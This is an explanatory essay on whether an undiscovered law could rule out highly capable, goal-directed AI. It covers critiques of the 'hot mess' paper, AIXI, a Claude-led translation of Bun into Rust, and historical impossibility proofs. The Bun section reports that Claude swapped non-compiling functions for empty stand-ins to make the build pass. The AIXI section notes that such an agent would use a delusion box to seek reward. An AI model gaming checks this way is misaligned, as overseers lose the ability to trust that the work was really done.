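The forum user RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a model could have high error-incoherence and hardly any error. For a single pass-or-fail test, as in the software example, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. An AI that passes 99 times in 100 has an error-incoherence of 99 per cent, while one that passes once in 100 has an error-incoherence of 1 per cent. So the measure can rise as an AI gets better at reaching its goal.

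This doesn't explain the effect of longer reasoning, because the longer attempts were no more accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* proposes instead that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the effect might come from the questions rather than the models.

RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets, but he agreed that the relationship between intelligence and coherence is complex. He also apologised for sloppy passages in the paper's accompanying blog post. In the revised paper, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship "inconsistent".

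In his reply, he says he expects smarter models to act *more* like optimisers of the outcomes their training rewards. He asks only whether their remaining failures will be consistent or erratic. If he is right, AI will become more goal-directed as it becomes more capable, but will sometimes fail unpredictably.

One argument in the paper does sound like a law. Hägele and colleagues write that systems that optimise a fixed quantity have "measure zero" among all *dynamical systems* (systems that change over time according to some rule). A system picked at random would have no chance of being an optimiser, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly 1/2. RobertM quotes Claude's answer that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, which language models plainly do. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said his point was that developers have to work hard to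 get any such property. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the argument is about all possible systems, so it is little guide to the ones people deliberately build.

### AIXI, an ideal agent that cannot run

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal goal-directed agent called AIXI, on which Ring and Orseau based theirs. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a theory of how its environment works. It discards the programs that contradict what it has observed and weights each remaining program by 2⁻ˡ, where *l* is the program's length in bits. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

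Suppose that only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter has eight times the weight of the longer, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. One action earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is about 0.89. A second action earns 0.9 in either case, so AIXI chooses the second.

No computer can run AIXI, because that would require solving the halting problem. Hutter also defined a computable version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. This version is still far too slow to use, because its computing time doubles with each extra bit of program length. With a limit of 100 bits, about as much as 12 characters of text, there are about 10³⁰ programs to consider. Hutter and several colleagues later built an approximation that needs far less computation, and it learned to play simple games such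 as noughts and crosses from experience.

AIXI shows that extreme capability and a fixed goal are logically compatible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses it as one example in arguing that superintelligent agents could have almost any goal. He also argues that this holds for physically possible agents, which AIXI alone can't show.

The definition leaves practical questions open. AIXI exists outside its environment, so nothing can damage it or rewrite its code. Ring and Orseau call this assumption unrealistic. AIXI also seeks reward, so it would use a delusion box if it found one. A real agent that required proof that its successors would keep its goals would face the Löbian obstacle. The definition also doesn't establish how much computing power a useful approximation would need, or whether training would produce one with the goal its developers intended.

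### Eleven days of work on one program

Some practical evidence comes from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), which describes how Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it, supervised the work alone. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

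Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and another made the corrections. The code then had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Sumner later found 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. The developer Simon Willison examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and reports finding convincing signs that it already runs on the new version of Bun (Willison, 2026).

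At first, copies of Claude interfered with each other's files. Later, when Sumner wanted all the code to compile, Claude replaced some of the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. This was closer to consistently pursuing the wrong target than to making a random mistake. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Errors don't have to accumulate if something keeps correcting them. Suppose a job has 100 steps and each goes wrong 1 per cent of the time. The chance of finishing without a mistake is about 37 per cent, but if reviewers catch and correct nine mistakes in ten, it rises to about 90 per cent. Hägele and colleagues found a similar benefit when they averaged several answers from o4-mini, as the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. They warn that averaging is often impractical for agents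 in the real world, where many actions can't be undone. Software is easier, because developers can test a change before anyone relies on it.

Any law that prevents capable machines from working steadily towards a goal would have to be consistent with the eleven days of work on the Bun translation. Defenders of such a law could reply that the goal was unusually clear, the tests already existed and a person was watching throughout. The translation is weak evidence about how an unsupervised AI would pursue a vaguer goal for years. But neither the Lebowski theorem nor the hot mess hypothesis gives a reason why an AI could not do so. Wireheading depends on how the goal is defined, and the incoherence found in experiments is a tendency that checking can reduce.

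## Whether an undiscovered law could still rule it out

An undiscovered law might forbid highly capable, goal-directed AI, just as conservation of energy made perpetual motion machines impossible in 1700, about a century and a half before the general law was established. Neil Lawrence's unfinished theory is an attempt to find such a law. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) that nobody can ever settle what is ultimately possible in physics. If she is right, nobody can completely rule out a hidden law. But any such law has to be consistent with what already exists, including people.

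### What human brains show

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives two arguments that people will be able to build human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine whose parts interact according to laws, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

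Both arguments are predictions about what engineers will achieve, but showing that no law forbids human-level intelligence is easier. Brains are physical objects that pursue goals and reason about everything from cooking to quantum theory, so every law of nature, known or unknown, must permit physical objects that do this. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a commentary on an essay by David Deutsch, remarks that Deutsch could have made his case by pointing to the brain, without appealing to the theory of computation.

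One objection is that the brain is not purely physical. Chalmers is sympathetic to some versions of this view, but he sees little evidence for the strong version needed to rule out such AI, in which nonphysical processes affect behaviour in ways that nobody could reproduce. An undiscovered law that forbade only manufactured intelligence would have to treat two identical arrangements of atoms differently because one grew and the other was made in a factory, and no known law of physics does that. If intelligence were possible only in living cells, engineers could try building with living cells.

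### Faster minds and more of them

The existence of people doesn't prove that anything more intelligent is possible. Chalmers considers three obstacles. The first is that people may already be near the highest possible intelligence, though he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper limit so recently. The second is that people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. The third, which he regards as perhaps the most serious, is that the improvements may shrink with each generation. If a machine designed a successor 10 per cent more intelligent, which designed one 5 per cent more intelligent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, no successor would ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first machine.

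A machine could outperform people even without being more intelligent in this sense. Suppose the most engineers could do was run a good scientist's mind as a program. If it ran at 1,000 times the speed of a brain, it would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch points out that such a program could be copied to many computers at the touch of a button. A thousand copies at that speed would do a million years of thinking in a year, and they could specialise in different fields and share their results.

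The copies might achieve less than we would expect from that total. If a scientist has a 1 per cent chance of finding a key idea in a year, 100 scientists working independently have about a 63 per cent chance that at least one finds it. But 100 identical copies that think the same thoughts still have only a 1 per cent chance, so they would need different experiences or methods to do better. Greater speed might not be enough either, because some ideas may be beyond a human mind at any speed, just as proving a theorem is beyond a mouse.

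Chalmers defines superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and he doesn't count extra speed as intelligence. Human brains provide little evidence that such a machine is possible. But the weaker kind discussed so far only has to be clearly better than the best humans, and most experts would do clearly better work if they had a thousand times as much time and a team of specialists. If engineers can run a mind as a program, a law against this weaker kind would have to stop them from speeding it up, copying it or letting the copies cooperate. The known limits on computing speed are far too high to do that.

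### Deutsch's principle

Deutsch also makes a much more general argument. Nat Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a set of notes on Deutsch's 2011 book, quotes his principle that everything the laws of nature don't forbid "is achievable, given the right knowledge". Deutsch reasons that if people could never achieve something, whatever they knew, that would be a regularity in nature. The regularity would have an explanation, which would be a law of nature.

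*Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) more exactly defines a task as possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a device could perform it or how well the device could keep its ability to perform it again. The paper adds that energy conservation alone doesn't rule out perpetual motion. A machine could supply 10 joules on every turn while its own energy fell from 0 to −10, −20, −30 and so on, and the total would never change. Such a machine can't run forever because a system's energy also has a lower limit.

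The principle that anything is achievable unless a law forbids it doesn't rule out a hidden law, because the exception covers undiscovered laws too. Deutsch relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle to show that human-level AI is possible. But that principle doesn't limit the time or memory a simulation may need, so simulating a brain might take longer than the age of the universe.

The condition "given the right knowledge" is also demanding. Buying the winning lottery ticket breaks no law of nature, and anyone who knew the number could do it, but nobody can learn the number in advance. So Deutsch's principle could still be true even if van Rooij and colleagues had proved that engineers can't find a human-like program in a realistic time.

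The principle also doesn't help anyone choose a method. In his 2012 essay, Deutsch wrote that research on human-level AI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He compared trying to build a machine that turns experiences and rewards into ideas with treating infections by balancing bodily humours. Much of the progress since then has come from training neural networks on examples and rewards. Deutsch could answer that the resulting systems still lack the creativity he requires, but he clearly underestimated what such methods could do.

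### Two track records

Repeated failure can be evidence for a law before anyone discovers it. If perpetual motion were possible and each serious design had a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that 300 designs would all fail would be about 5 per cent, whereas if a law forbade perpetual motion, they would be certain to fail. Someone who began with even odds should then consider a law about 20 times as likely as no law. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the designs as independent, when many overbalanced wheels repeated the same mistake.

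A single working machine would have refuted a law against perpetual motion, whereas billions of people already show that general intelligence is possible. Machines have also beaten the best humans at chess and Go, and in 2026 they helped prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. So no law keeps machines at or below the human level in every intellectual task.

Progress towards a goal doesn't always show that the goal is possible. Better bearings might let a supposed perpetual-motion wheel spin for an hour instead of a minute, but its net work per turn would never rise above zero. AI would be in a similar position if machines improved but always levelled off below the best humans. In chess and Go, however, they overtook the best humans and continued to improve.

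An undiscovered law could still limit breadth, allowing a machine to outperform people in any one field but not in nearly all of them. If systems built in very different ways all levelled off at about the same breadth, that would be evidence for such a law. A plateau in one type of system would be much weaker evidence. For example, a model trained only to imitate human writing might stop improving near the human level because of its training data.

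These differences make a hidden law against superintelligence much less likely than a hidden law against perpetual motion was in 1700, although nobody can calculate the exact odds. A law limiting how far AI could improve itself without human help is harder to rule out, because nobody has yet observed such self-improvement over many generations.

### Von Neumann's proof

The force of any newly announced law against AI will depend on its assumptions, which experts don't always examine carefully. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what many physicists took to be a proof that quantum mechanics rules out *hidden variables*. Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probability of each possible measurement result. Hidden variables would be unknown properties of a particle that determine the result in advance. Von Neumann concluded that if they existed, "the present system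 of quantum mechanics would have to be objectively false". According to *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014), physicists widely accepted the proof because of his reputation.

Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, trace the mistake in von Neumann's proof to one of its four assumptions. He assumed that the average of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure both at once. This is true of ordinary quantum states, but von Neumann also required it of groups of particles whose hidden variables were all the same. Measuring a given quantity would produce the same result for every particle in such a group, so the average would be that result.

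For example, measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives either +1 or −1, in suitable units. Let *Z* be the result for the vertical direction, *X* for a horizontal direction, and *D* for the diagonal halfway between them. In quantum mechanics, *X* + *Z* is the same as √2 × *D*, so measuring it gives about 1.41 or −1.41. But if hidden variables fix *X* and *Z* at +1 or −1 each, their sum is 2, 0 or −2. Therefore no hidden variables can satisfy von Neumann's assumption, so he ruled them out.

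The assumption has to hold only for the averages that experiments measure. If 1,000 electrons are prepared so that *Z* is always +1, quantum mechanics predicts that *X* will be +1 for about half of them and −1 for the rest, while *D* will be +1 for about 854 and −1 for about 146. Hidden variables could give each electron such values in advance. The average of √2 × *D* would be about 1, which is the average of *X* (about 0) plus the average of *Z* (1), so the assumption would hold for the group even though it would fail for each electron.

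The philosopher Grete Hermann identified this gap in 1935, but physicists took little notice. They went on citing the proof, as *Grete Hermann* (2008) recounts. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics. The physicist John Bell, unaware of Hermann's work, made the same criticism in 1966. Dennis Dieks defends von Neumann in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018). According to Mermin and Schack, Dieks treats the disputed assumption as a definition, which could not be false. Even if he is right about what von Neumann meant, Bohm's theory shows that the proof doesn't rule out every kind of hidden variable.

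Hermann also argued that the success of a mathematical theory so far doesn't show that undiscovered laws must have the same structure. Her argument also supports the worry that an undiscovered law could rule out highly capable, goal-directed AI, since we can't tell from the known laws what the others forbid.

Bell's best-known theorem, from 1964, is narrower. It shows that no theory can match the predictions of quantum mechanics if hidden variables fix the results and nothing done to one particle can instantly affect another far away. Experiments have since confirmed the quantum predictions. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that even results like Bell's only set constraints. Turning one into a *no-go theorem*, which shows that some goal is unattainable, requires further assumptions that depend on the goal. For example, two ordinary computers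 joined by a cable can reproduce the quantum statistics by sending each other signals. Likewise, the no-free-lunch theorems become a no-go theorem for AI only if we also assume that it must do well on every possible problem.

### Perceptrons

AI research has its own example of an impossibility result that people read too widely, although in this case the proofs were correct. A *perceptron* is a simple type of neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It has a set of detectors, each of which reports 1 or 0 about some feature of a picture. The perceptron multiplies each report *f* by a weight *w* and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

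*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *wₙfₙ* > θ

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved that no perceptron can always tell whether a figure is in one piece if each of its detectors sees only a small area of the picture. A drawing of three long horizontal bars, one above another, shows why. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. If both links go up, the bottom bar is separate, and if both go down, the top bar is separate. If one goes up and the other down, the figure is in one piece.

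With both links up, the figure is in two pieces, so the total must not exceed the threshold. Suppose it is 1 below. Turning only the left link down makes the figure one piece, so it must raise the total by more than 1, say by 2. The same is true of turning only the right link down. No detector covers both ends, so turning both links down raises the total by 2 + 2 = 4, to 3 above the threshold. The perceptron then classifies the figure as one piece, although the top bar is now separate. Any other numbers that give the right answers for the first three figures also give the wrong answer for the fourth.

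The theorem covers only networks with one layer of weights. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) recalls that people took the book as proof that the whole neural-network approach was dead, when it had shown "something much less than this". He admits that the book misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of the approach. The human brain was a counterexample to the wider reading from the start, because it is a network of neurons and people can see whether a simple figure is in one piece.

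A second layer solves the problem of the three bars. One unit in the first layer responds if at least one link is down, and another responds if both are. The second layer outputs "one piece" if only the first of these units responds. Papert describes a small network that learned an equivalent task, telling whether two digits differ, after 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle. He was unimpressed by how long it took and thought people were seriously exaggerating the power of the new networks. Today's leading AI models are neural networks with many layers.

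*Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) argues that many no-go theorems in physics are useful because they show researchers which assumption to drop. The perceptron theorem can be useful in the same way. Its proof works because a perceptron adds up the evidence from the two ends separately. To avoid the error, a network needs units that respond to combinations of evidence, and the extra layer provides them.
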